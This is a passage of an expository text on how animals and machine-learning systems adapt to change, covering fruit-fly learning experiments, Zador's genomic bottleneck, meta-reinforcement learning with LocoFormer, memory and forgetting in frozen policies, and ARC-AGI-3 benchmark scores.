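A learner starts out ignorant and makes mistakes that an animal with the right instincts avoids. The ability to learn can also have drawbacks of its own. Versace (2015), in *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics*, cites experiments in which fruit flies bred for better learning had shorter lives and less competitive larvae.

According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, David Stephens argued in 1991 that learning is advantageous when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one. If conditions never change, selection can build in the right behaviour. If they change so erratically that the past carries no information about the future, there is nothing to learn. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of a fruit-eating animal, which can inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are.

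Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested a version of this idea on fruit flies. Suppose a fly must lay its eggs on one of two foods, A or B. Food A is the right choice in a share $F$ of generations, called the fixity of the best action. The fly's own experience points to the right food with probability $R$, the reliability of experience. The fly succeeds with probability $F$ if it always chooses A and with probability $R$ if it follows its experience. Learning is therefore better if $R$ exceeds $F$ by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of learning.

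The same comparison tells a fly what to do when instinct and experience disagree. If experience favours B, the probability that A is still the right choice is

$$P(\text{A is right}\mid\text{experience favours B})=\frac{F(1-R)}{F(1-R)+(1-F)R}$$

With $F=0.9$ and $R=0.8$, this is 69%, so the fly should ignore its experience. If $F$ falls to 0.6, it drops to 27%, so the fly should follow its experience. Change therefore favours learning when it lowers $F$ by making ancestral habits wrong, but favours instinct when it lowers $R$ by making an individual's own experience misleading.

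In 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred flies for learning. They let females encounter two smells, one paired with palatable food and the other with food that tasted bad. The females then laid eggs on foods with the two smells, and the experimenters always raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the food whose smell had been paired with palatable food. Good learners became more common within about 15 generations.

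Dunlap and Stephens used this method but varied both how often the same choice was the right one and how often the bad taste was a reliable guide. The doctoral thesis behind the work, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that after 30 generations the combination of these two factors determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. In a second experiment, either smells or colours were the reliable guide. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever had been reliable for their population.

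The second result suggests that evolution can prepare an animal to learn some things quickly and others slowly. *Origins of Knowledge* describes a similar bias in rats, which readily associate a taste with sickness, and sights and sounds with an electric shock, but have more trouble with the opposite pairings. An animal that adjusts quickly in one test may therefore be slow in another, like the seal that learned to choose between locations far faster than between bars.

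Direct tests of this kind are rare. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe a consensus that the predictability and time scale of change matter, but point out that "change" has different meanings in different models.

Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated evolution. Each of 1,000 animals had a small neural network that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as colour. The animals inherited all the network's weights and could adjust four of them by learning. They spent the first part of their lives sampling food and the rest eating, and those that gathered more energy had more offspring. The link between cue and quality shifted every 1, 10 or 100 generations.

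Learning evolved readily, but less so in nearly constant environments or when lives were short. To see why lifespan matters, suppose an animal spends its first 20 time steps sampling food, gaining no energy, and this raises the average value of its later meals from 0.6 to 0.9. If it lives for 500 time steps, it gathers 480 × 0.9 = 432 units of energy, compared with 300 without learning. If it lives for only 50, it gathers 27, compared with 30.

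Conditions in this simulation stayed the same throughout each animal's life, and the flies had only one lesson to learn. These studies help explain why animals learn at all, but not why some can abandon what they have learned when the rule changes, as in a reversal test. Selection can probably act on that ability too, since Versace cites a breeding experiment in which differences in reversal learning among male honeybees were partly heritable.

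Evolution can also produce responses that fall between instinct and learning. *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto) gives the example of water fleas that grow defensive armour when they detect signs of predators. The flea already has this response and only needs to detect the condition that calls for it, without learning that armour helps. A walking policy that infers a motor fault from its recent sensor readings works similarly. A stickleback, by contrast, learns by trying different ways of handling food and keeping those that work best.

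### Is the comparison fair?

It may be unfair to compare an adult animal with a policy trained from random weights if evolution has already shaped much of the animal's behaviour. Zador makes the strongest case for this view. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and colts can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning algorithms.

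Zador describes animals as the product of two nested loops: evolution, which runs over generations with number of offspring as the reward, and learning, which runs within one lifetime. Training an artificial network from scratch has to accomplish what both loops do in animals. Comparisons between training steps and animal experience should therefore include the animal's ancestry as well as its lifetime.

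The outer loop can't store a finished brain in the genome, however. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least $10^{14}$ in all. Specifying the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11}\approx 37$ bits, so a full wiring diagram would need at least about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits per letter hold $6\times10^{9}$ bits, too few by a factor of about 600,000. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome must therefore encode rules for wiring a brain.

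Zador suggests that the bottleneck favours general rules that suit many tasks, and points out that the parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing have similar wiring. If the bottleneck does favour such rules, that might help explain why animals cope with new situations. The calculation shows that evolution has to compress what it passes on, but it doesn't show that compression makes animals flexible. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome has room to specify every connection.

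Inherited structure and learning also work together, so a response can depend heavily on evolution and still be flexible. Young rats have an innate ability to make mental maps, but they have to learn each map. They form one the first time they explore outside the nest and a new one in each new place. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina argues against dividing animals into intelligent and mechanical ones because innate knowledge and simple learning support flexible behaviour.

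### What people bring to a new game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on such prior knowledge. The researchers designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then changed the game's appearance or controls but kept the underlying structure, reward and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

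| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space filled with patterns like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
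| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| All the visual knowledge above made useless | 20 | 40 |

The most useful knowledge was very general. People lost more time when they couldn't tell objects from the background than when they could see objects but not recognise them. Plain blocks also hid the purpose of the game. In the original, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did when both were blocks. In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and many gave up before the end, so the average time probably understates the difficulty.

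Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on altered versions of a smaller game, to check whether the alterations had simply made the games harder to see. They gave the agent a bonus for curiosity because standard methods never reached the goal. Hiding the meaning of objects, hiding the objects themselves, or disguising the platforms and ladders did not significantly affect its performance. It took nearly twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the design of the agent's network, which applies the same visual filters across the whole screen. Even an agent "trained from nothing" can therefore have some built-in knowledge.

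Knowing what the pictures in a game represent explains only a small part of people's speed advantage over the agent. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish a small game with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million for either version. The unfamiliar pictures therefore reduced people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to a factor of about 600. The remaining advantage doesn't come from learning ability alone, because people still knew how arrow keys and gravity work and that games have goals.

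The same knowledge can make people perform worse than chance. In another game, a robot and a princess stood in a space with hidden rewards. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players had relied on a cue that usually works in games, much as the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

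### The finished agent

One reply to the fairness objection is that users need an agent that works, however it was produced. A walking robot that falls when a motor fails is still a problem for its owner, even if a horse had the advantage of a longer evolutionary history. The objection matters more when researchers ask why a policy failed after a change. The learning algorithm may be poor, or it may be good but have had too little varied experience. Schilling and colleagues' 2019 claim was about the algorithms, but a comparison with adult animals can't separate these two explanations.

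Chollet's measure of intelligence is meant to account for a system's prior knowledge as well as its training, but nobody can quantify how much knowledge a horse inherits. A more practical approach is to train the machine across many tasks, as in meta-learning, so that it has a counterpart to evolution.

Another is to raise animals and machines in matching conditions. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* notes that the networks researchers usually compare with animals have no bodies and passively receive data that someone else has chosen. Its artificial fish grew up in virtual tanks that copied the conditions of the real ones. Using reinforcement learning with a reward for curiosity, they came to prefer their own group, as the real fish did. This design matches experience within a lifetime, but it still does not match the animals' evolutionary history.

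### Children and agents in the same arena

The best-known attempt at a shared test is the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena in which an agent looks for food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced it with tests adapted from experiments on animals. In a competition that year, entrants built agents without knowing the test tasks, which covered ten categories of animal cognition. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the results disappointing. Even the best agents did significantly worse than a child in every category except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity (judging quantities).

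In a 2022 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues directly compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 artificial agents, including the two best from the competition. Children and agents did about equally well at basic navigation. The children were better at making detours, finding food by ruling out the places where it couldn't be, and keeping track of food that had gone out of sight. Both groups did poorly when they had to use tools.

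The results cover only agents from 2019. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested newer agents on 900 tasks. These agents included Dreamer-v3, the algorithm later used to retrain the model car with socks on its wheels. The comparison with children also has the problem Dubey and colleagues identified, that children already have years of experience with walls, ramps and hidden objects. The 2022 comparison shows that some trained agents did worse than children. It doesn't show whether they would do worse than rats or crows, because no animal played the tasks in the arena, even though the tasks come from animal research.

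### Traps for evolved behaviour

Animals can fail badly when a change makes an inherited rule wrong. Sea turtles usually hatch at night and crawl towards the brighter, lower horizon, away from the dark shapes of dunes and plants. This leads them to the sea on a natural beach, but if there are street lamps or hotels behind the beach, it can lead them inland, where many die of exhaustion or are eaten by other animals. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a cue that used to guide animals well now leads them to a harmful choice.

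The turtles' rule is a shortcut, like following the opponent's paddle in Pong, and it worked for many generations. In the fruit-fly model's terms, fixity was so high that selection would not have favoured learning. A hatchling also makes the journey only once, so it can't learn from a fatal mistake.

Animals can learn to avoid some traps. *Links Between Cognition and Fitness* (2022), a collection edited by Blandine Doligez and Laure Cauchard, includes a review of when this is possible. According to the editors, it depends on the constraints the animals face, the type of learning and individual traits such as personality. An animal that survives its first bad choice and quickly notices the result should have a better chance of learning to avoid a trap than a turtle does.

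The wider evidence on whether clever animals do better in the wild is mixed. The editors cite studies in which individuals that did well on cognitive tests also survived or reproduced better, and others that found no link or a negative one. In one experiment, pairs of great tits that solved a problem at their nest raised more young than pairs that did not, perhaps because they brought more food. Large-brained bird species tolerate cities better on average, but some small-brained species also cope, for example by breeding more often. None of these findings measures how fast an animal adjusts to a particular change.

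Caution can also keep animals from trying something new. Gouldian finches have either red or black heads, and the black-headed birds are more reluctant to enter an unfamiliar, dense habitat. About 70% of the wild birds are black-headed, so this reluctance could hurt the species if its usual habitat changes.

### Habits that outlast their reward

Long practice can make an animal's learned behaviour less flexible. In an experiment the psychologist Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets. Some earned 100 pellets and others 500. Adams then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with an injection that caused sickness, and gave the rats access to the lever again without any pellets. The rats with less practice pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, but those with more practice pressed about as much.

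Psychologists call the persistent response a habit. A model-free controller would respond the same way, while the less practised rats behaved more like a planner. The value of the pellets had changed in the same way for both groups, so the difference probably came from the extra practice.

It is unclear whether practice has the same effect on people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had practised for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people who had practised for three days did not. In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments, including an attempt to repeat the 2009 one, in which longer training failed to produce habits. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues reported a joint study by four laboratories, with a plan registered in advance,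 in which the amount of training had no overall effect. An exploratory analysis suggested that the amount of training might matter for people with low stress, but that needs a separate test.

These failures make the rat result the firmer example of practice making behaviour rigid, but they don't show that people have no habits. A few days of button pressing may be too little to form one, and people may work out what the experiment is about.

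### The species that are left

Animals cannot cope with every change, and many populations are shrinking as their environments change rapidly. Kenneth Rosenberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that North America had lost nearly 3 billion birds since 1970, or 29% of the total. Such losses are not a direct measure of poor adaptivity, because birds whose nesting meadow is ploughed up may have nowhere else to go, however quickly they learn.

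Animals living today also give too favourable a picture of adaptivity, because they descend from those that survived earlier changes. If 100 species each had a 50% chance of surviving any major change, purely by luck, about three would be left after five changes. Each of those three would still have only a 50% chance of surviving the next one. In reality, selection also makes species better at surviving change, but mainly the kinds of change their ancestors met. Crickets have probably lost legs throughout their history, whereas turtles met electric light only in the last century and a half.

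The spider monkeys' later reversal scores had a similar bias on a small scale. With artificial agents, researchers can avoid this bias by testing every policy they train, including those that fail at the first change.

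## Training a policy to adapt while it runs

Zador's picture of evolution as a slow loop around a fast one suggests a way to build machines that adapt. In meta-learning, engineers use slow training in place of evolution and reward it for producing a policy that learns quickly within its own short run. They then freeze the weights, so the finished policy can adapt only through its memory. When the memory records the policy's own actions and their results, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. People can also add instruction to the memory. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assembly robot, which can discover a tight fit from contact but may need a demonstration or correction to learn a new order of parts.

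### Rewarding the total over several attempts

The training procedure differs from the ordinary one in only a few steps:

1. Draw a task at random, such as walking with a particular body, without telling the policy which task it is.
2. Let the policy attempt the task several times in a row. The robot goes back to the start after each attempt, but its memory stays.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the total reward from all the attempts.
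4. Clear the memory and draw a new task.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, train their policy to maximise a total that can be written as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[G_1+\gamma^{n_2}G_2+\cdots+\gamma^{n_k}G_k\big],\qquad G_i=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_{i,t}$$

Here $k$ is the number of attempts, $T$ is the length of each, and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of attempt $i$. $G_i$ is the discounted reward from attempt $i$ alone. The exponent $n_i$ is the number of steps in all earlier attempts, so discounting continues from one attempt to the next. The expectation is over tasks and what happens in them.

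Exploration becomes worthwhile when the policy is trained to maximize its total reward over all its attempts. In the earlier example with two levers, one worth 1 and the other −2, a single blind pull loses 0.5 on average. If the agent has ten pulls, the first still loses 0.5 on average, but the agent learns which lever is good and can earn 9 from the other nine. If training scored each pull only on its own reward, the policy would learn not to explore.

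The best possible policy for this objective acts as if it kept a belief about the hidden task. Run and Ding give a formula for this belief, which can be written as

$$b(\xi)=\frac{p(\xi)\,L(\xi)}{\sum_{\xi'}p(\xi')\,L(\xi')},\qquad L(\xi)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\Pr(\text{result}_j\mid\text{situation}_j,\text{action}_j,\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a possible task and $p(\xi)$ is how common it was in training. $L(\xi)$ is a product over the $n$ records in memory, and each factor is the probability that task $\xi$ would have produced the recorded result. The denominator makes the beliefs in all possible tasks add up to 1. Suppose 10% of the training robots had a locked knee. A locked knee fails to move on 95% of commands, and a healthy one fails on 5%, perhaps because the foot is caught. After one failure the belief that the knee is locked rises from 10% to 68%, and after a second to 98%.

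An ideal agent then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under its belief, including the value of what the action will reveal:

$$V(o,b)=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma V(o',b')\,\big]$$

The value $V$ depends on the belief $b$ as well as the observation $o$, and $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen the result. Run and Ding give a simpler, approximate rule that averages the best policies for all possible tasks, weighted by belief. With one pull left and no information, an agent following this rule would pull a lever at random, although it would do better to pull neither.

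A trained network need not calculate any of this explicitly, as long as its behaviour has the same effect. In the formula, $p(\xi)$ multiplies everything else, so the belief in a task that never occurs in training is zero, and no evidence can raise it. Real networks are less strict, since they can respond sensibly to tasks similar to those they know. Still, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning* (Xu, Li and Ren, 2024) notes that most current methods generalise only to tasks drawn from the training distribution.

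### From hidden states to long memories

In 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues introduced RL² ("RL-squared"), which uses slow reinforcement learning to train a network to do fast reinforcement learning. The network is recurrent, meaning it summarises the past in a fixed number of values that it updates at every step. These values carry over from one attempt to the next, and the network does its fast learning by updating them.

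In 2021, Ashish Kumar and colleagues gave legged robots a short memory. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, estimates properties such as friction and load from a fraction of a second of movement. Gravina and colleagues' robot infers motor faults in much the same way. In 2023, DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent (AdA) on a vast range of simulated tasks, and the agent adapted to new tasks on about the same time scale as people.

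AdA uses a transformer, which keeps a record of individual steps and calculates how much weight to give each one for every decision. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the work that led to AdA, reports that transformers can use events up to 1,500 steps back. But a standard transformer compares every step with every other, so doubling the history quadruples the computation. *METTA* (2026) reduces this computation by combining a detailed memory of the current episode with summaries of earlier ones.

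A longer memory also lets engineers vary the simulator much more during domain randomization, if the policy can use that memory to work out which robot it is controlling. A policy with little memory has to find one way of walking for all the robots it can't tell apart, and this compromise works less well the more the robots vary.

### LocoFormer

Liu and two colleagues published LocoFormer in September 2025. All three work at Skild AI, which builds general-purpose robot controllers, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The robots varied in the arrangement and range of their joints, their weight distribution and how strongly their motors followed commands. None copied the exact specifications of a robot on the market.

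The policy outputs a target position for every joint in a long standard list, and each robot uses the entries for the joints it has. The policy receives no description of the body it is controlling. In training, it practiced for a random length of time, restarting after each fall, before a final attempt.

The memory works in segments of 128 steps, and each of the network's layers can access one segment before the current one. With six layers, information can come from up to six segments back, which together with the current one makes 7 × 128 = 896 steps. At 50 steps a second, this upper limit is about 18 seconds, nearly 450 times the span of the sensor readings in Gravina and colleagues' policy. On a real robot, the policy has direct access to only the last 255 steps, about five seconds, and older information reaches it through intermediate results.

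Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on models of ten real robots that it had never controlled. Each robot had 1,000 trials on rough ground, with its physical properties varied. The score is how far the robot got towards a random goal, where 1 means it reached the goal.

| Robot | LocoFormer, no practice | LocoFormer, 5 seconds of practice | Recurrent network | Short memory, told the body's layout | Specialist for that robot |
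|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Spot (four legs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| G1 (humanoid) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Practice adds little on average because the policy also adapts during the test. It matters most for TRON1, which often falls before the policy has learned to balance it. The recurrent network had the same training, so its low score reflects the type of network and perhaps how well it was tuned. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory length. The comparison with the fourth system doesn't either, because that system had only 64 steps of memory but also received a description of the body. In a further test with twice the usual variation, all four types of robot stayed up longer the more time they had to adapt, which is better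 evidence that time helps.

The researchers also recorded activity inside the network while it controlled four humanoids. The activity patterns were similar across the robots during the first second, but after five seconds the patterns for each robot formed a separate cluster. This would be expected if the network were identifying which body it controlled.

Liu and colleagues altered real robots while the policy was running. When they locked a knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. A robot rolling on wheels began to step when they locked the wheels, and rolled again when they released them. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot at first, then found that large swings of the thighs moved it along. This recovery took seven or eight seconds according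 to the paper's text, but tens of seconds according to a figure caption. A two-legged robot without ankles fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third.

These tests are demonstrations without reported success rates, so they show that such recoveries are possible but not how reliable they are. Liu and colleagues estimate that training costs about 500 times as much as it does for a specialist policy. That is cheap per robot when the cost is spread over 100,000 robots, but not for someone who owns only one.

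### How new is a locked knee?

Training did not include a locked knee, and robots that walk on three legs were outside the range of generated bodies. But training did vary how far joints could move and how strongly motors responded, and a knee that can hardly bend is close to one that can't bend at all. The policy had also been trained to balance bodies with their weight in many different places. So although the injury as a whole was new, its components were probably near the edge of the training range. Liu and colleagues describe their ranges only as much wider than usual, so we can't tell how near.

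Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot took about a minute to find a new gait, compared with two or three seconds for LocoFormer. The six-legged robot had been prepared only with an intact body, so the change it faced was less familiar. Much of LocoFormer's speed probably comes from earlier experience with related bodies. A motor that turned the opposite way from its command would be a harder test of LocoFormer, because weakening a motor or restricting a joint never produces that effect.

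LocoFormer also weakens the case that Schilling and colleagues made for modular control. It drives all the joints with one network and can still cope with losing the use of a leg, so separate leg modules are not necessary for this. They may still be useful, because LocoFormer needs a lot of training and the earlier simulation studies found that separate leg networks often learned faster than a single one. Liu and colleagues did not compare LocoFormer with a modular controller.

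### Rules the model fails to infer

*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how far experience in memory can help world models, the networks that predict what an action will lead to. The test environment is a grid in which hidden rules change what commands do. One rule turns every command by 90 degrees, another adds a wind that blows the agent south, and a third makes it bounce off walls. The models were trained on single rules and tested on new pairs, such as a turn combined with wind. During testing their weights stayed frozen, but each model had access to up to 256 records of random moves made under the current rules.

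The models predicted the agent's next position correctly 31.6% of the time without records and 69.3% of the time with 256 records. They could therefore combine familiar rules in new ways.

Other models each faced one rule that was missing from their training. Many did very well. Accuracy on a 90-degree turn, for example, rose from 33.9% to 98.9%. The most important exception was a gate that blocked sideways moves in every even-numbered row, even though the models had trained on gates in odd rows and in columns. With records, accuracy on the moves that the gate should have blocked fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, while overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 87.3%.

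Those moves made up 507 of 4,096 test cases, about an eighth. The overall figure implies that the models were right more than 99% of the time on the rest. They predicted ordinary movement almost everywhere, as if the gate did not exist. A model can ignore the gate and still have high average accuracy because the gate rarely affects a move. If the 256 records contained a similar share of blocked moves, about 30 of them showed the gate's effect, and the models still failed to use this evidence.

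More training did not reliably solve such problems. On the unseen pairs, the benefit of records was 34.5 percentage points higher with the largest training budget than with the smallest. But when a planner used the predictions to steer towards a goal, the benefit peaked at 45.9 points and then fell to 26.6 at the largest budget. With enough training, error on the unseen pairs began to rise while error on the single rules kept falling.

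Another response is to make the training tasks more varied. Most earlier studies had tested adaptation only within narrow families of tasks, so *OmniRL* (2025) generates small decision problems in which both the results of actions and the rewards are completely random. In the belief formula, this gives many more tasks a nonzero $p(\xi)$, but each gets only a small share, so the policy needs more evidence to tell them apart.

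### When memory is out of date

Policies trained this way can depend heavily on their memory. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that got better at adjusting a bottle and placing a cup over successive episodes. When the researchers blanked its history, success stayed near zero. When they supplied only the first episode's history throughout, success rose once and then stopped rising. The blank history may itself have disrupted the policy, but the second result shows that the policy needed fresh experience to keep improving.

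This dependence becomes a weakness when the environment changes, because the old records no longer match it. Yan and colleagues measured this by giving models records from the wrong rules. Every row of the table covers the same models and tasks, with unseen pairs of rules.

| Records supplied | Correct predictions (%) | Goals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 7.7 |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1 | 42.3 |
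| Right rules, different map | 69.1 | 40.8 |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0 | 2.4 |

The agent did worse with records made under the wrong rules than with no records. In this experiment all the records were wrong, but after a real change an agent has a mix of old and new records, almost all old at first, with the share of new ones growing slowly.

Unlearning a fact can take the agent as long as it spent confirming it, because the belief formula multiplies the evidence from all records as if they came from the same task. Suppose the knee in the earlier example moves normally 100 times and then locks. Each normal movement makes "healthy" 19 times more likely relative to "locked", and each failure reverses one of those steps. The agent needs 100 failures to return to its starting belief and one more to favour "locked".

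An agent that allows for change, like the one with the swapping levers, does much better. If it assumes a 1% chance at every step that the knee has locked or come free, two failures reduce its belief that the knee is healthy from about 99% to 21%. But a policy will learn to allow for change only if training rewards it for doing so. The objective at the start of this section doesn't, because it keeps the task fixed for the whole episode and old evidence therefore stays valid.

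Run and Ding therefore ask whether the training data include cases in which useful experience becomes invalid and the policy gains by changing its behaviour. If not, they doubt that scale alone will produce the ability to adapt to such changes. LocoFormer's response to the locked wheels is a counterexample in that its formal objective doesn't include these changes. It is only a partial one because Liu and colleagues mention heavy disturbances during training, and because a memory that reaches directly back only five seconds soon loses old evidence anyway.

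### Forgetting

A limited memory is the crudest form of forgetting, because a record counts fully until it drops out. Qin, Jiang and Zhu studied a smoother form in *Learning to Adapt* (2026). They analysed a simplified transformer whose memory $S$ fades a little at each step before a new record is added:

$$S_i=\lambda S_{i-1}+v_i k_i^{\top}$$

The last term is the new record, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the old ones fade. A record $n$ steps old has weight $\lambda^n$. If $\lambda$ is 0.98, the weight halves every 34 steps. At 50 steps a second, new records would then outweigh old ones about 0.7 seconds after an abrupt change. With a memory of 896 equally weighted records, this would take nine seconds.

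Qin and colleagues proved that such fading lowers the error in predicting a quantity that drifts gradually, but their result does not cover choosing actions or sudden faults. Forgetting also makes estimates noisier than necessary when nothing is changing, because with $\lambda$ at 0.98 the agent in effect averages over only about 50 steps.

Some evidence that forgetting helps agents that act comes from methods that relearn as they run. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) lets learned action values fade, an idea taken from models of how rodents behave in changing conditions. One test used a simulated car whose engine gradually loses power. Across six changing environments, the method did better than the algorithms it was built on and had the best average rank of all those tested. These results support forgetting as a principle, but a policy with frozen weights would have to forget in its memory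 instead.

### Detecting a change

An agent can also keep its full memory until something appears to have changed, then discard everything from before the change. Domberg and Schildbach's model car used a change detector to decide when to relearn, and a policy with frozen weights could use one to decide when to clear its memory.

The alarm's sensitivity is hard to set. If a healthy knee fails to move on 5% of steps, and the failures are independent, it will fail twice in a row about once in 400 steps. At 50 steps a second, an alarm triggered by two consecutive failures would clear a healthy robot's memory roughly every eight seconds. Waiting for four failures in a row would make false alarms rare but slow the response to a real fault. The belief-updating agent is less affected because it can revise its belief without discarding anything. After two failures, one normal movement raises the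 probability it assigns to a healthy knee from 21% back to 84%.

In principle, a transformer can learn such strategies by itself. In *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Ito and Imaizumi proved that transformers can approximate the standard methods for changing environments closely enough to achieve nearly optimal dynamic regret, and that they can learn this approximation from suitable training. Frozen weights therefore don't make the task impossible, but a policy trained on unchanging tasks won't necessarily have learned the strategy. Direct tests are still small. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) presents its tests in changing grid worlds as a proof of concept.

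### Retrieving only what still applies

Forgetting and clearing the memory both discard experience that would be useful if the old conditions returned. A policy can instead store everything and retrieve only the records that fit the present situation. A delivery robot could then recall how it walked on ice last winter without letting those records affect its walking in summer.

Whether the records help depends on how the system chooses them. Run and Ding warn that searching for similar-looking situations may return experience gathered under different rules, and that searching for past successes may return behaviour that no longer works. Yan and colleagues' table supports the first warning. Records from a different map with the right rules were as useful for prediction as records from the same map, while records from the same map with the wrong rules did harm, so a system that matched records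 by the look of the map would have ranked the harmful ones above useful ones from a different map.

They also tested a simple form of retrieval, which found the most similar record and used its outcome to make a prediction. Even when all 256 records were made under the right rule, it did worse than the full model on each of the 13 rules left out of training. On the 90-degree turn, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the full model. Retrieval would probably work better if it matched records by what actions led to, since a record in which "left" moved the agent up identifies the rule on any map. But just after a change, an agent has few recent results to search with, so retrieval can't entirely avoid the delay in noticing the change.

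To find out which remedy works, Run and Ding propose testing the same policy under the same schedule of changes with three different memories. The policy would have its full history in one run, only recent events in another, and only the events since the change in a third. The third run would show how well the policy could do with perfect detection. LocoFormer returned to its old conditions when the researchers released the locked wheels, but the robot could have started rolling either by using what it remembered or by working out afresh that the wheels turned.

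## Large pretrained models in unfamiliar environments

LocoFormer learned to adapt by controlling 100,000 robots that differed mainly in their bodies. Large language models are trained much more broadly. Companies train them to predict text from a vast collection, then use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and release them with frozen weights. In an unfamiliar environment, such a model can adapt only by reasoning over the record in its context. If it succeeds quickly in an environment unlike anything in its training, it has fluid adaptivity by both 2019 criteria.

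### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that scores agents by how few actions they need, tests this directly. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. In official runs, the prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise contains only instructions for replying. An easy opening level lets the player discover the basic controls.

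The designers at the ARC Prize Foundation allowed only very general knowledge to help, such as knowing that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". This removes much of the advantage that familiar pictures gave the players in Dubey and colleagues' study.

To check that two games differed enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs 100 lines of code and one 100-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar. The test compares the games only with each other, so it can't detect a resemblance to material in a company's training data.

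The foundation also tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. A game qualified only if at least two of its ten testers finished every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this selection and doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all. Players were paid $5 for each game they solved but nothing for using fewer actions, so they may have used more actions than they needed, which would raise the human baseline.

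### From under 1% to 100%

In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. These predictions made its search more efficient, but it still relied on chance to find a winning combination. When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best large model scored 0.50% on 55 private games. The games were different, so the scores don't show which system was better.

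The large models then improved very fast. The table combines scores from *Results*, the ARC Prize foundation's running list, with those Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
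| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

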